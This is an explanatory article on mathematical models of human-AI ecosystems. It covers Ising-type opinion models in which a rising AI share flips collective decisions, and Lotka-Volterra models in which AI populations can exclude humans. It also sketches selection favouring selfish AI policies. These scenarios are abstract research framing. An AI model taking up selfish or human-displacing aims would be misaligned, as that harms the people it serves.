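# Human-AI ecosystem models: simulating the long-run effects of advancing AI on society

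## What a human-AI ecosystem model is

A human-AI ecosystem model is a set of equations or a computer program in which a population of humans and a population of AI systems affect each other's state, behaviour or numbers. Researchers use such models to work out what would happen in the long run if AI systems became more numerous, more capable or less dependent on people. For instance, *Human-AI ecosystem with abrupt changes as a function of the composition* (Contucci, Kertész and Osabutey, 2022) examines whether a society reacts smoothly or abruptly when the fraction of machines in it rises. The field has no standard model. Physicists and economists have each used the mathematics they already knew, so their models look quite different.

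These models share four parts. The first is the populations, which the modeller defines by choosing what counts as a member and how members can differ. The second is the interactions, meaning who affects whom and how strongly. The third is a rule of change, which turns the state of both populations at one moment into their state at the next, although some models skip these steps and solve directly for the equilibrium. The fourth is the outcome measured, such as average opinion, population size or economic output. The choice of outcome matters because a future with high output and few humans scores well on economic output but badly on human population size.

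### Origins

The idea is older than the computer. In June 1863 Samuel Butler, an English writer then living in New Zealand, published a letter titled *Darwin Among the Machines* in The Press, a Christchurch newspaper, under the name Cellarius. He treated machines as a new kingdom of life that develops much faster than animals do, and he predicted that humans would become to machines what horses and dogs are to humans. He thought people might be comfortable, because machines would need them for food, repairs and building new machines, and so it was reasonable to suppose that "the machines will treat us kindly".

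Butler thought this dependence would last only until machines could reproduce by themselves, and he saw that people have an interest in bringing that about. His letter ends by calling for the destruction of every machine. It is hard to know how seriously he meant any of it, because after reusing the theory in his novel *Erewhon*, he told Charles Darwin in a letter of 11 May 1872 that it was "obviously absurd" and that he had first developed it "for mere fun".

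The argument also has a gap, because dependence gives machines a reason to keep humans in existence but not necessarily to treat them kindly. People depend on sheep, for example, but do not always treat them kindly. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, start from Butler's conjecture and build a model of natural selection to find out when dependence leads to kindness.

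Farmer and Belin (1991), in *Artificial Life*, predicted more earnestly that human-designed organisms would probably reproduce and evolve on their own within fifty to a hundred years. Their nearest example was the computer virus, which copies itself but at that time needed human programmers to evolve. Farmer and Belin called this kind of dependence symbiotic, meaning that one species redesigns another to the benefit of both, much as engineers revise the blueprints of a car. They expected the artefacts eventually to gain control over their own design. Improvements from one generation could then go directly into the next, and evolution would speed up enormously.

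### The basic terms, in a noisy restaurant

Both of those texts argue in words. An imaginary restaurant can show what a model adds. Once a minute, every diner adjusts their voice to the room, speaking at 10 units of loudness plus half the average loudness of the previous minute.

The diners are the agents, the members of the modelled population. The half is a parameter, a number that the modeller sets in advance and keeps fixed while the model runs. The model has feedback because each voice adds to the noise, which then raises each voice. Starting from silence, the loudness goes 10, 15, 17.5, 18.75 and so on, approaching 20. A loudness of 20 is an equilibrium, a state that the model does not leave unless something disturbs it, because 10 plus half of 20 is 20.

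If we call the parameter g, the equilibrium is 10/(1 − g), so diners who match nine tenths of the room's loudness settle at 100 units. At g = 1 there is no equilibrium, and the noise grows without end. This value is a threshold, meaning a parameter value at which the long-run outcome changes in kind.

The restaurant becomes a human-AI ecosystem model if voice assistants with a g of 1.2 take some of the seats. If the AI share, α, is the fraction of all agents that are AI, the average response in the room is 0.5 + 0.7α. The room settles at about 67 units with an AI share of 50 per cent, at 125 with 60 per cent, and at 1,000 with 70 per cent. Above 5/7, or about 71 per cent, it never settles.

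The threshold at 5/7 follows from the premises, but the arithmetic cannot show whether any real restaurant behaves this way. One premise is plainly false, because no loudspeaker or throat can reach 1,000 units. If no agent can exceed 100, the room has an equilibrium at every AI share. Loudness is then about 87 at a share of 5/7, which is harmless, and rises to 100 without a jump as the share approaches 1. The catastrophe occurred in the original model only because it had no realistic limit on loudness.

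The real models can likewise show what follows from a set of premises and, if someone varies the premises one at a time, which of them the conclusion depends on, but they cannot show what will happen. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) acknowledges this limit. Its equations yield human decline in some parameter ranges, augmentation in others and oscillation in still others, and the paper describes these results as "conditional outcomes". Contucci and colleagues claim more, writing that their model has the potential to forecast how a joint decision of humans and AI will turn out. That seems premature, because they chose their parameter values for illustration and themselves name collecting data as an important next step.

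### Mix, numbers and behaviour

People use "population effect" for three different things, and results about one do not carry over to the others.

The restaurant example has a changing mix, since the number of seats stays the same and only the AI share varies. The 2022 opinion model works the same way.

A second kind of model tracks how populations grow and shrink, and it descends from a model of fish populations. Hosni and Vulpiani (2018), in *Data Science and the Art of Modelling*, recount how Umberto D'Ancona studied catches from three Adriatic ports and noticed that the proportion of cartilaginous fish, which prey on smaller fish, had grown during the First World War, when there was very little fishing. The mathematician Vito Volterra explained this with a pair of equations that Alfred Lotka had already derived in a different way. For x prey and y predators, the equations are dx/dt =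 ax − bxy and dy/dt = exy − cy. Prey multiply at rate a, and predators die off at rate c. The xy terms represent encounters between the two, which reduce the number of prey and increase the number of predators.

Setting both rates of change to zero gives an equilibrium with x = c/e and y = a/b. With a = 1, b = 0.1, c = 0.5 and e = 0.02, the equilibrium is 25 prey and 10 predators (in thousands, say). Fishing that removes both species at a rate of 0.2 lowers a to 0.8 and raises c to 0.7, which gives 35 prey and 8 predators. When fishing stops, the balance shifts back toward the predators, as D'Ancona saw. Unlike the restaurant, this system keeps circling its equilibrium after a disturbance instead of returning to it. Modellers who replace the fish with people and AI systems have to choose the signs of the xy terms, which determine whether the relation is predation, competition or mutualism,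 in which each population benefits from the other.

The third kind of model tracks how selection changes the behaviour of a population. Imagine 100 AI copies that follow a helpful policy and 100 that follow a selfish one. Each year the helpful group grows by 10 per cent and the selfish group by 20 per cent. After ten years there are about 259 helpful copies and 619 selfish ones, so the helpful fraction has fallen from 50 to 30 per cent even though no copy changed its policy. This can happen without any AI system wanting to reproduce. Lo and Zhao argue that AI already meets the conditions for such a process: AI model families replicate when companies deploy them, vary through training, and compete for computing power and money.

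A model can combine all three, as theirs does, but it helps to keep them separate when interpreting a result. If the human and AI populations both double, the AI share stays the same, so a finding about the share doesn't show whether the doubling matters.

### Solving, stepping and simulating agents

The formula 10/(1 − g) is an exact solution that covers every value of g below 1 and shows the threshold. Simulating the same equation step by step gives the sequence 10, 15, 17.5, which shows how long the room takes to settle, but only for the one value of g used. Someone who simulated only 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 could not tell from the results that the threshold is at 1.

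Researchers use simulation because most models with several interacting quantities can't be solved with a simple formula. *Dynamics of Human-AI Collective Knowledge on the Web* (2026) uses five quantities that change together as people and language models write for a shared archive and learn from it. Simulation also lets a researcher replace one part of a model, such as the curve that links a language model's skill to the quality of its training data, and run it again.

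Agent-based simulation goes further by representing each agent separately, so it needs no equation for the average. In the restaurant example, each diner would have a seat, a temperament and a few neighbours within earshot, and some would leave early. The game of life is a related method, which Farmer and Belin use to illustrate how simple rules can produce complex behaviour. Each square of a checkerboard is either alive or dead, and its next state depends on its eight neighbours. This rule produces "gliders" that travel across the board and "glider guns" that emit them, which few people would guess from reading it.

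There is no generally accepted account of how humans and AI influence each other, and the details of their interactions are unknown. Contucci and colleagues describe two ways to model them. A modeller can build a complex agent-based model with many parameters and fit it until the simulation mimics "behaviour which is thought to be reasonable", or build an oversimplified model that keeps a few basic elements and can be solved completely with mathematics. They choose the second approach, which has limitations. In their model, every agent is in contact with all the others and every opinion is a yes or a no, and the model does not include time.

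The problem with the first route is the word "reasonable". A model with enough adjustable parameters can reproduce almost anything its maker finds plausible, so a good fit is weak evidence. Hosni and Vulpiani defend crude models by drawing on a dialogue that the mathematician Alfréd Rényi wrote with Archimedes as a speaker. They argue that building such a model forces you to define every notion and separate what is important from what is not. They add that the social sciences have nothing like Newton's laws to start from, so modellers have to rely on intuition and analogy. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) instead emphasises what simple models omit, including differences between agents, the rivalry between AI owners and the way regulation changes along with the technology. With so little data available now, starting simple looks like the better choice, though the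 restaurant's missing ceiling shows how it can go wrong.

### Are 10,000 copies one agent or 10,000?

All of this assumes that the agents can be counted, which is trivial for humans but not for AI. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that a group of 10,000 AI agents had resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, the agents all ran on one model. If an ecosystem model included these agents and 10,000 humans, the AI share would be 50 per cent if each running copy counted as an agent, but about 0.01 per cent if all the copies counted as one. Any threshold in the AI share therefore depends on how copies are counted.

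In a model of opinion, the natural unit is one opinion holder. If 10,000 copies of an AI would all give the same answer to a yes-or-no question, asking all of them yields no more than asking one. This is a reason to count them as a single agent, though one that needs far more weight in the model than any person because it can hold 10,000 conversations at once. But copies need not agree, since even identical ones begin to differ once they receive different instructions and messages. OpenAI encouraged different groups of agents to try different approaches and later passed the most useful insights between groups; the agents sent 2.7 million messages during the Navier–Stokes work.

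In a model of production, the unit is one worker, so each copy of an AI adds to the total. OpenAI's *The work now within reach* puts the company's research organization at 3.1 "agent-workdays" for every workday of human labour in mid-August 2026, based on an eight-hour day. By the same measure, 10,000 agents over the 88 hours between the first launch and the solution amount to at most 110,000 agent-workdays. This measures effort, so a copy that spent all 88 hours on a dead end counts in full. A modeller therefore still needs a rate for converting an agent's workdays into a person's.

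Lo and Zhao choose a third unit. Their AI instance is a fixed amount of compute, enough to run one copy of a reference model. If the agents in the example each needed four times that much, they would count as 40,000 instances. One can measure compute without deciding where one agent ends and the next begins. But that boundary still matters elsewhere in the model, because Lo and Zhao assume that instances with the same policy choose their actions independently. They concede that this is only an approximation when several instances make up one large copy. Part of their argument is that a lineage (a group of instances with a shared heritable policy, such as a model family) can do best by mixing two behaviours, and that advantage disappears if the whole lineage acts in unison.

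Philosophers and lawyers have also faced this problem. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) reviews the candidates that the philosopher of mind David Chalmers has proposed for the individual behind a conversation: the abstract model, the hardware, a virtual instance of the model, or a "thread" of successive instances that continue the conversation. Hardware is a poor candidate because no single machine corresponds neatly to one conversation. One drawback of choosing a virtual instance is that a system can switch models partway through a conversation.

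Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, propose counting bundles of coherent goals to decide whom to hold liable when a swarm of copies does damage. They admit that these bundles are very difficult to find in a swarm. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, counts AIs as users encounter them, so one model on one cluster of chips counts as a hundred if it serves as a hundred virtual friends. Even with the unit settled, Shiller's 95 per cent interval for the total in coming decades spans several orders of magnitude.

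Whether to treat each copy of an AI system as a separate agent depends on the model. A sensible test is whether copies can differ in what the model measures. Contucci and colleagues give every AI agent its own yes-or-no opinion on questions such as whether to operate on a patient. This fits a hospital with many different diagnostic systems much better than one that runs 10,000 copies of the same system.

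## How the share of AI agents can abruptly change collective opinion

Suppose human doctors and many different AI diagnostic systems decide together whether to operate on a patient, and the hospital slowly replaces doctors with AI systems. In the 2022 model of Contucci and colleagues, a tiny rise in the AI share can make the group's average answer jump from one side to the other, instead of drifting gradually from what the doctors prefer to what the AI systems prefer.

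The mathematics comes from the Ising model, which physicists designed to explain how a magnet gains and loses its magnetism. In the model, each atom acts like a small arrow that points up or down and tends to line up with the others. Contucci and Ghirlanda's *Modeling Society with Statistical Mechanics* had already applied the same mathematics to people, using contact between two cultures as its example.

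### From single opinions to an average

Each agent has an opinion of +1 ("operate") or −1 ("don't operate"). The average opinion, m, lies between −1 and +1, and m = 0.5 means three quarters of the agents want to operate.

These opinions depend on three numbers. The bias, h, is an agent's own leaning before it hears from others. The pair coupling, J, is how strongly each agent pulls every other agent toward its own opinion, and a negative J makes agents prefer to differ. The three-way coupling, K, acts on agents in groups of three. Every agent interacts equally with every other, so only the average opinion matters.

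The model gives each possible arrangement of opinions among N agents a cost:

cost = −N(Km³/3 + Jm²/2 + hm)

An arrangement's probability is proportional to e^(−E), where E is what physicists call its energy, so arrangements with lower energy are more likely. If nothing else mattered, the group would settle on the arrangement with the lowest energy.

But a group can split in far more ways than it can agree. Among 100 agents, only one arrangement has everyone saying "operate", while about 10²⁹ have a 50–50 split. If K is 2.016 and the other two numbers are zero, the unanimous arrangement is about 1.5 × 10²⁹ times as likely as any single even split, so unanimity for "operate" and an even split are roughly equally likely overall. If K is 1, the unanimous arrangement is only about 3 × 10¹⁴ times as likely as any single even split, so an even split is far more likely overall.

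The entropy, S(m), measures these numbers. It is the logarithm of how many arrangements have average opinion m, divided by N. In a large group, the equilibrium is the value of m that maximises

φ(m) = Km³/3 + Jm²/2 + hm + S(m)

At a maximum the slope of φ is zero. The slope of S(m) is −artanh(m), where artanh is the inverse of the S-shaped function tanh, so the condition becomes

m = tanh(Km² + Jm + h)

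The sum in brackets is the total push on each agent. An agent chooses "operate" with a probability of 73 per cent when the push is 0.5 and 98 per cent when it is 2. An average opinion solves the equation if the push it produces results in that same average. The equation can have several solutions, in which case the equilibrium is the one with the highest φ.

### The jump at K ≈ 2.016

When J and h are zero, an average opinion of 0 always solves the equation. As K rises from zero, this is at first the only solution. At K ≈ 1.72 a second stable solution appears near 0.80, but its φ is lower, so the equilibrium stays at 0. The two solutions have equal φ at K ≈ 2.016. Just above that value, the equilibrium jumps to about 0.95, so the group goes from evenly split to about 97 per cent in favour. If K instead falls from zero, the average opinion jumps to about −0.95 at K ≈ −2.016.

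With pair coupling alone (K and h at zero), the average opinion stays at 0 until J passes 1. It then moves away from 0 continuously, without a jump, reaching about ±0.17 at J = 1.01 and ±0.50 at J = 1.1.

Contucci, Mingione and Osabutey (2023), in *Limit theorems for the cubic mean-field Ising model*, later proved that the jump exists in a model without bias and worked out how pair coupling (J) changes the threshold. By their equations, the threshold in K falls from 2.016 to about 1.20 if J is 0.5, and the average opinion then jumps to about 0.88. A jump still occurs when J is negative, if K is large enough. The 2.016 threshold therefore applies only when there is no bias or pair coupling, and it has no wider significance for real societies.

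### What three-way coupling assumes

The three-way term multiplies three opinions together. If two agents share an opinion, their product is +1 whether both say +1 or both say −1, so a positive K pushes the third agent toward +1 in either case. This differs from peer pressure in small groups. For example, two colleagues who agree that the patient should not have the operation would make a third more inclined to operate.

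Contucci and colleagues write that positive couplings favour aligned opinions. That is true of pair coupling, but a positive three-way coupling favours alignment only on +1. If every agent says −1, the penalty from the three-way term is at its maximum. I can think of few hospitals that work this way, and the paper's medical example doesn't explain why one would.

The same formula explains why an evenly split group can be stable. Suppose chance moves the average opinion from 0 to 0.1. With K = 2 alone, the push is 2 × 0.1² = 0.02, which sustains an average of only 0.02, so opinion falls back toward 0. With J = 2 alone, the push is 0.2, which sustains an average of almost 0.2, so the small majority grows. Three-way coupling has a strong effect only once there is a large majority.

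### Two populations

The full model splits the agents into an AI group with average opinion m₁ and a human group with average opinion m₂. The AI share is α, and the overall average is m = αm₁ + (1 − α)m₂. Each group has its own bias, and every combination of groups has its own coupling. J₁₂ links an AI agent to a human, for instance, while K₁₁₂ links two AI agents to one human. Maximising φ for both groups at once gives two equations:

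m₁ = tanh(h₁ + J₁₁αm₁ + J₁₂(1−α)m₂ + K₁₁₁α²m₁² + 2K₁₁₂α(1−α)m₁m₂ + K₁₂₂(1−α)²m₂²)

m₂ = tanh(h₂ + J₁₂αm₁ + J₂₂(1−α)m₂ + K₁₁₂α²m₁² + 2K₁₂₂α(1−α)m₁m₂ + K₂₂₂(1−α)²m₂²)

They are long, but every term is again a push. The factors of α appear because a group with more members exerts more influence. (The published version of these equations counts each pair term twice, which looks like a slip because it does not follow from the paper's own energy formula.)

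The biases are not free choices either. Contucci and colleagues work them out from the opinion that each group would hold by itself, which they write as m₁* for the AI group:

h₁ = artanh(m₁*) − K₁₁₁m₁*² − J₁₁m₁*

The human bias has the same form. This matters because a change in a group's internal coupling also changes its bias.

The paper then draws phase diagrams, which are maps of the equilibrium for each combination of AI share and one coupling. In the cases it reports, humans tend to prevail on the −1 side at a low AI share and AI agents on the +1 side at a high one. A line marks the AI share at which opinion flips:

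| What increases | AI share needed for a flip |
|---|---|
| Three-way coupling between humans and AI (K₁₁₂ and K₁₂₂) | falls |
| Three-way coupling among AI agents (K₁₁₁) | falls |
| Three-way coupling among humans (K₂₂₂) | rises |

For some parameter values, collective opinion makes two separate jumps. For others, a very small share of AI agents can flip it, so Contucci and colleagues conclude that a seemingly modest proportion of AI agents may prevail over humans.

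The result in the first row depends on which answer the modeller labels +1. A positive three-way coupling favours +1 whichever group holds it, and in these diagrams that group is the AI agents. If the AI agents favoured −1 and the humans +1, the same increase in coupling between the groups would help the humans. The result is therefore not evidence that closer contact between people and AI gives AI more influence.

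A positive K₂₂₂ by itself would push humans toward +1, away from their original opinion. The opposite effect reported in the third row presumably comes from the bias formula, which makes the human bias more negative as K₂₂₂ rises.

### A flip without three-way coupling

An illustration with invented numbers shows that none of this is necessary for an abrupt flip. Give each AI agent a bias of +0.5 and each human a bias of −0.5. Set every three-way coupling to zero, and let all pairs of agents have the same coupling J. The equations shrink to

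m₁ = tanh(0.5 + Jm) and m₂ = tanh(−0.5 + Jm)

Now raise the AI share from 49 to 51 per cent:

| Pair coupling J | Average opinion at 49% AI | Average opinion at 51% AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.009 | +0.009 |
| 1 | −0.043 | +0.043 |
| 1.5 | −0.73 | +0.73 |
| 2 | −0.93 | +0.93 |

With J = 0, the two groups ignore each other, and a small change in the AI share has a small effect on opinion. With J = 1, the effect is almost five times as large but still smooth. Once J passes about 1.27, opinion jumps as the AI share crosses one half.

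The average doesn't show how much individual humans change. With J = 2, about 99 per cent of humans say −1 before the jump, and about 94 per cent say +1 after it. Their bias stays the same, but they change their answer because everyone else influences them, including other humans who have changed theirs.

Contucci, Gallo and Menconi had already found jumps of this kind in *Phase transitions in social sciences*, an earlier model of immigrants and residents that used only pair couplings. As the immigrant share rose, the average cultural trait moved from the residents' to the immigrants', smoothly if the coupling between the two groups was weak, but with a jump at a critical share if it was strong enough. That share was one half if the groups started with equally strong and opposite views, as in the illustration above, but could be arbitrarily small for other starting views.

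The immigration model and the later AI model give conflicting results about cohesion. In the immigration model, the share of immigrants needed to cause a flip rose when immigrants imitated one another more and fell when residents did. Contucci and his co-authors called this counter-intuitive and attributed it to the balance of energy and entropy.

The bias formula gives a simpler explanation. Suppose a group on its own has an average opinion of 0.5. To reach that average, its members need a bias of 0.55 if they don't influence one another, but only 0.05 if they have a pair coupling of 1. The coupled group looks just as convinced from outside, but its members agree mostly because the others agree. When they mix with people who think differently, they lose most of that support.

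For AI, this distinction could matter more than the number of agents. The model implies that a hundred diagnostic systems that copy one another, like the second group, would be much easier to sway than a hundred that each reached the same answer from their training, like the first.

Three-way coupling adds a stable undecided state with a jump on either side, which pair coupling lacks in a single population without bias. Suppose, again only for illustration, that K₁₁₁ is 4 for AI agents, K₂₂₂ is −4 for humans, and every other coupling and bias is zero. The strength of three-way coupling within a group is proportional to the square of that group's share. When the AI share is very low, coupling among humans is strong and their average opinion is close to −1. That average weakens to about −0.95 as the AI share approaches 29 per cent. Humans then become undecided, and the overall average jumps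 from about −0.67 to 0. It stays at 0 until the AI share reaches 71 per cent, then jumps to about +0.67.

A society like this would go a long time without a majority on either side. If researchers observe this somewhere, a model with three-way coupling could be a reasonable candidate. A single flip would give them no reason to prefer that model.

### When the AI share makes no difference

If both groups have the same couplings and no biases, the AI share α has no effect. Both equations then reduce to the one-population equation, which does not contain α.

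Contucci and colleagues point this out for equal three-way couplings. They also say the model is not specific to humans and AI, since researchers have used the same class of models for immigration, health, education and energy conservation. The AI share matters only because the modeller gives AI agents different parameter values from humans, and no measurement in the paper supports the difference.

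In one of the paper's own cases, the three-way couplings within each group are equal, there are no biases, and only the coupling between the groups varies. The paper reports transitions once the AI share is large enough. But swapping the labels "human" and "AI" would leave the equations unchanged, so whatever happens at an AI share of 80 per cent must also happen at 20 per cent. The transitions come from mixing two groups rather than from having more AI, since mixed trios are most common when the groups are of similar size.

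### Why a society might not flip at the threshold

According to the 2022 paper, humans can respond to smooth change with feedback, but abrupt change could have irreversible consequences. The paper's equilibrium rule doesn't support the claim about irreversibility, because the equilibrium is always the solution with the highest φ, whatever happened before. If opinion flips when the AI share rises past 50 per cent, it flips back when the share falls below that level.

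Irreversibility requires hysteresis, which means that a system's state depends on its past as well as on present conditions. The equations allow this because a solution can be locally stable, so that the group returns to it after any small disturbance, even when another solution has a higher φ. Predicting what happens then requires a rule for how agents change their opinions. Suppose that agents reconsider one at a time, each responding to the current average, and that the population is very large.

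In the illustration with biases of ±0.5, if J is 1.5 and the group starts with only humans, the −1 majority now survives after the AI share passes the 50 per cent threshold. The majority weakens to about −0.49 as the AI share approaches 57.7 per cent, and then opinion jumps to about +0.79. If the AI share then falls, the +1 majority survives until the share reaches 42.3 per cent. Between those two shares, the group's opinion depends on its history as well as on the model's parameters.

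With J = 2, the old majority persists even after AI agents with a bias of +0.5 have replaced every human. The average opinion stays at −0.80 because the majority exerts a push of 2 × (−0.80) = −1.6, which outweighs the bias. Each new AI agent joins a group that disagrees with it and mostly adopts the group's answer. The coupling that produced the most dramatic flip in the table can therefore also prevent a flip.

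The 2023 proof shows that the undecided state remains locally stable for every K as long as J is below 1, so an undecided population need not jump to a majority opinion when K rises past 2.016. With J and h at zero, a polarised population would keep its majority until K fell to about 1.72.

Samanta, Mukherjee and Zhang (2024), in *Mixing Phases and Metastability for the Glauber Dynamics on the p-Spin Curie-Weiss*, studied how long an old state can last in models with couplings among three or more agents and no pair coupling. At each step, one randomly chosen agent reconsiders its opinion, and the study measures how many steps the group needs before its starting point no longer matters. If φ has a single ordinary peak and no other flat point, the number of steps grows only slightly faster than the size of the group. If φ has several peaks, it grows exponentially with group size. In a simulation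 with four-way coupling and two peaks, groups of 80 or more agents always exceeded the limit of 10,000 steps. Samanta and colleagues also cite a 1966 proof that pair coupling alone leads to exponential growth when it is strong enough.

At K = 2.016, a group moving from undecided to polarised must pass through averages near 0.56, where φ is about 0.048 lower than at either end. The typical wait for this to happen by chance therefore grows roughly as e^(0.048N), a factor of about 120 for 100 agents and about 10²¹ for 1,000. A committee could become polarised by chance in a reasonable time, but a large population would need some outside shock.

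The jump in the 2022 model is perfectly sharp only in an infinitely large population. With J = 2 and biases of ±0.5, a group of 100 that includes 51 AI agents would be on the +1 side only about 87 per cent of the time. In a group of 1,000 with 510 AI agents, the +1 side would be almost certain at equilibrium. But the larger group is also the one that might never reach equilibrium if it starts on the −1 side. So the threshold may be a poor guide to when opinion in a large society would change.

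### The other premises

Contucci and colleagues acknowledge some of these limits. They call the dynamics behind their equilibrium "a special one" and say that real opinions may change in quite different ways. They note that a medical team facing a critical decision probably doesn't have enough time to reach equilibrium, and that a constant flow of new data could keep a system from ever settling. They conclude that more realistic models have to include time. They also treat the probability rule, in which lower-energy arrangements are more likely, as a working hypothesis that researchers should test against data.

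These models assume that everyone is in contact with everyone else because this makes the equations solvable, but it also makes jumps in collective opinion easier to produce. In a version of the Ising model where agents stand in a line and respond only to their immediate neighbours, pair coupling never produces a jump, however strong it is. Real organisations lie between these two extremes. An AI system that advises thousands of people may bring an organisation closer to full contact, but the 2022 model can't represent this because all its agents have the same number of contacts.

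The model also leaves out population growth, so the agents' decisions cannot change the AI share. If a hospital bought more AI systems whenever their answer prevailed, each flip would raise the AI share further, and the threshold would be part of a feedback loop. Contucci and colleagues argue that falling costs will increase the number of machines, which is a reason to study higher AI shares, but no equation in the model describes this growth.

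The model also doesn't include a correct answer. An opinion of +1 means "operate", which is good for a patient who needs surgery and bad for one who doesn't. Contucci and colleagues describe the flip as a point beyond which AI machines may gain "control prevalence", and they suggest that institutions could use such models to set boundaries. But if the AI systems are more accurate than the doctors, capping the AI share to prevent a flip would lead to more deaths. An institution would need to know how often each group is right and whether their mistakes coincide to set a sensible limit, and the model includes neither.

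Most later work on the three-way model has made its mathematics more complete without making the model more realistic. *Phase diagram and fluctuations in the cubic mean field Ising model* (Can and Dang, 2026) classifies the equilibria for every positive K and any J and h. For each K, there is a threshold for the pair coupling J. Below it, opinion changes smoothly as the bias h varies, and above it, opinion jumps at exactly one value of h.

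Their formulas imply that three-way coupling makes jumps possible over a wider range of coupling strengths than the case without bias suggests. A jump requires J above 1 when K = 0, but only above about 0.33 when K = 1. With no pair coupling, a gradual change in bias can cause a jump once K exceeds about 1.30, well below 2.016. In a hospital, a change in bias could be a new guideline that makes every agent slightly more willing to operate.

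Other papers address how finite populations differ from infinite ones. *Stein's method and a cubic mean-field model* (2024) derives bounds on how quickly fluctuations in the average opinion approach their large-population form. In *The inverse problem beyond two-body interaction*, Contucci, Osabutey and Vernia (2022) recovered K, J and h from simulated opinions. All of these papers model a single population of identical agents, so they clarify what causes the jump but do not test whether humans and AI systems influence one another in this way.

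## Competition, mutual benefit and minimum population size

In the opinion models, the numbers of humans and AI systems change only when the modeller changes them. Population models try to explain the numbers themselves. The simplest has one population and goes back to Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that a population N grows in proportion to its size, so dN/dt = rN. If the growth rate r is positive, such a population grows exponentially forever. Verhulst added a brake in 1838, and García-Algarra, Galeano and colleagues (2013), in *Rethinking the logistic approach for population dynamics of mutualistic interactions*, trace how it acquired its best-known form:

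dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

Here K is the carrying capacity, the population size that the available resources can sustain. A population far below K grows at almost the full rate r, and growth stops at K.

The Lotka–Volterra competition equations let a second population use up some of the room. For H humans and A AI systems, they are

dH/dt = r_H H(1 − (H + aA)/K_H)

dA/dt = r_A A(1 − (A + bH)/K_A)

For humans, r_H is births minus deaths when resources are plentiful, and K_H is the number of people that food, land and energy can support. For AI, r_A is how fast the number of systems grows when nothing limits it, and K_A is the number that chips, electricity and money can keep running. The last two parameters, a and b, describe the effect of each population on the other. If a is 0.2, each AI system takes up as much of the human capacity as a fifth of a person. The parameter b measures the human effect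 on AI in the same way.

### Who survives when humans and AI compete

At an equilibrium with both populations present, both brackets are zero. Solving for H and A gives

H = (K_H − aK_A)/(1 − ab) and A = (K_A − bK_H)/(1 − ab)

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose the human capacity is 10 billion and the AI capacity is 40 billion, with a = 0.2 and b = 1. The human population then settles at 2.5 billion and the AI population at 37.5 billion. Without AI, the human population would settle at 10 billion.

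To find out whether a population survives, imagine that it has almost disappeared and check whether it can recover. If humans are very rare, AI is at its capacity and takes up aK_A of the human capacity, so humans can recover only if K_H is larger than aK_A. AI can likewise establish itself among humans only if K_A is larger than bK_H. This leaves four possible outcomes, which Luo and Hong, in *Coevolution Based Adaptive Monte Carlo Localization (CEAMCL)*, set out when they borrowed the equations to help robots work out where they are:

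| Can humans recover when rare? | Can AI grow when rare? | Long-run outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Both survive |
| No | Yes | Only AI survives |
| Yes | No | Only humans survive |
| No | No | Depends on the starting numbers |

In the example, AI at capacity takes up 8 of the 10 units of human capacity, so humans survive. If the AI capacity rises to 60, AI takes up 12 units, and humans die out. Ecologists call this competitive exclusion. The threshold is an AI capacity of 50, and the level at which the human population settles falls gradually to zero as the AI capacity rises towards it. That level is 1.25 when the AI capacity is 45 and 0.25 when it is 49.

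In the last row of the table, unlike the others, the outcome depends on history, as with hysteresis in the opinion model. With the original capacities but a = 0.5 and b = 5, a few AI systems cannot establish themselves among 10 humans, and a few humans cannot recover among 40 AI systems. *On the Cause and Consequences of Coinfection*, which applies the equations to parasites that share a host, calls these priority effects.

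Ecologists often summarise these conditions by saying that two species coexist if each limits itself more than it limits the other. This summary is easy to misread, because each AI system in the example has only a fifth of a person's effect on human growth, yet 60 of them exclude humans. *Synthetic Ecosystems* uses a version of the equations in which both species have the same capacity, so an effect below 1 could never exclude the other species. If humans and AI both had a capacity of 10 in the example, with the original a and b, AI would die out instead. Humans are therefore excluded mainly because the example assumes that the world can hold far more AI systems than people.

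Luo and Hong point out that multiplying both capacities by the same number does not change the outcome. Humans still die out when the capacities are 20 and 120 instead of 10 and 60.

The survival conditions do not include the growth rates, so in this model the speed at which AI multiplies does not affect whether humans survive, unless the outcome depends on the starting numbers. Growth rates do determine how long the populations take to change. If humans grow by 1 per cent a year when resources are plentiful, AI adjusts almost at once, and the AI capacity is 60, humans take about 500 years to fall from 10 to 1. The long-run result that humans die out is correct, but it assumes that nobody changes the parameters for centuries.

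The survival conditions, unlike a threshold in the AI share, do not depend on how the modeller counts copies. Counting four running copies as one AI system lowers the AI capacity from 60 to 15 but raises *a* from 0.2 to 0.8, so their product is still 12.

Other premises affect the result more. *Multi-species coexistence in Lotka-Volterra competitive systems with crowding effects* adds a limit on growth at high densities and finds that two or more competing species can then always coexist. In the example, humans would survive if anything kept AI below 50. *Can a More Variable Species Win Interspecific Competition?* notes that the classical equations do not represent resources explicitly. The single number a therefore combines competition over electricity, land and everything else, so the model cannot show what would happen if people protected farmland but let data centres take the electricity.

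### Mutual benefit and the missing ceiling

In a mutualism, aA and bH change sign and create room instead of taking it up. The equilibrium becomes

H = (K_H + aK_A)/(1 − ab) and A = (K_A + bK_H)/(1 − ab)

If the capacities are again 10 for humans and 40 for AI, and the benefit is 0.1 from AI to humans and 1 from humans to AI, humans settle at about 15.6 and AI at about 55.6, both above the levels they could sustain alone.

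If the benefits are large enough, the populations have no equilibrium. An extra human makes room for b more AI systems, which make room for ab more humans, and so on. This is the same feedback as in the noisy restaurant example, with ab in place of g. If a rises to 0.5, the populations settle at 60 and 100. At 0.9 they settle at 460 and 500, and at 1 they grow without limit.

Above that threshold, the equations stop making sense. If two identical populations start at capacity, grow at 10 per cent a year when alone and rare, and have an effect of 2 on each other, both reach infinity in just under seven years. *The role of nestedness and saturating feedback in bipartite ecological systems* (2026) also describes this unbounded growth in standard models with many species.

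The usual remedy is saturation, where each additional partner helps less than the one before. In a model by Wright that García-Algarra and colleagues describe, the limit comes from the time an animal needs to handle its food. People similarly have limited time to use AI. Setting a and b both to 1 previously led to endless growth. If we also replace the benefit A in the human equation with A/(1 + A/50), which can never exceed 50, humans settle at about 41 and AI at about 81.

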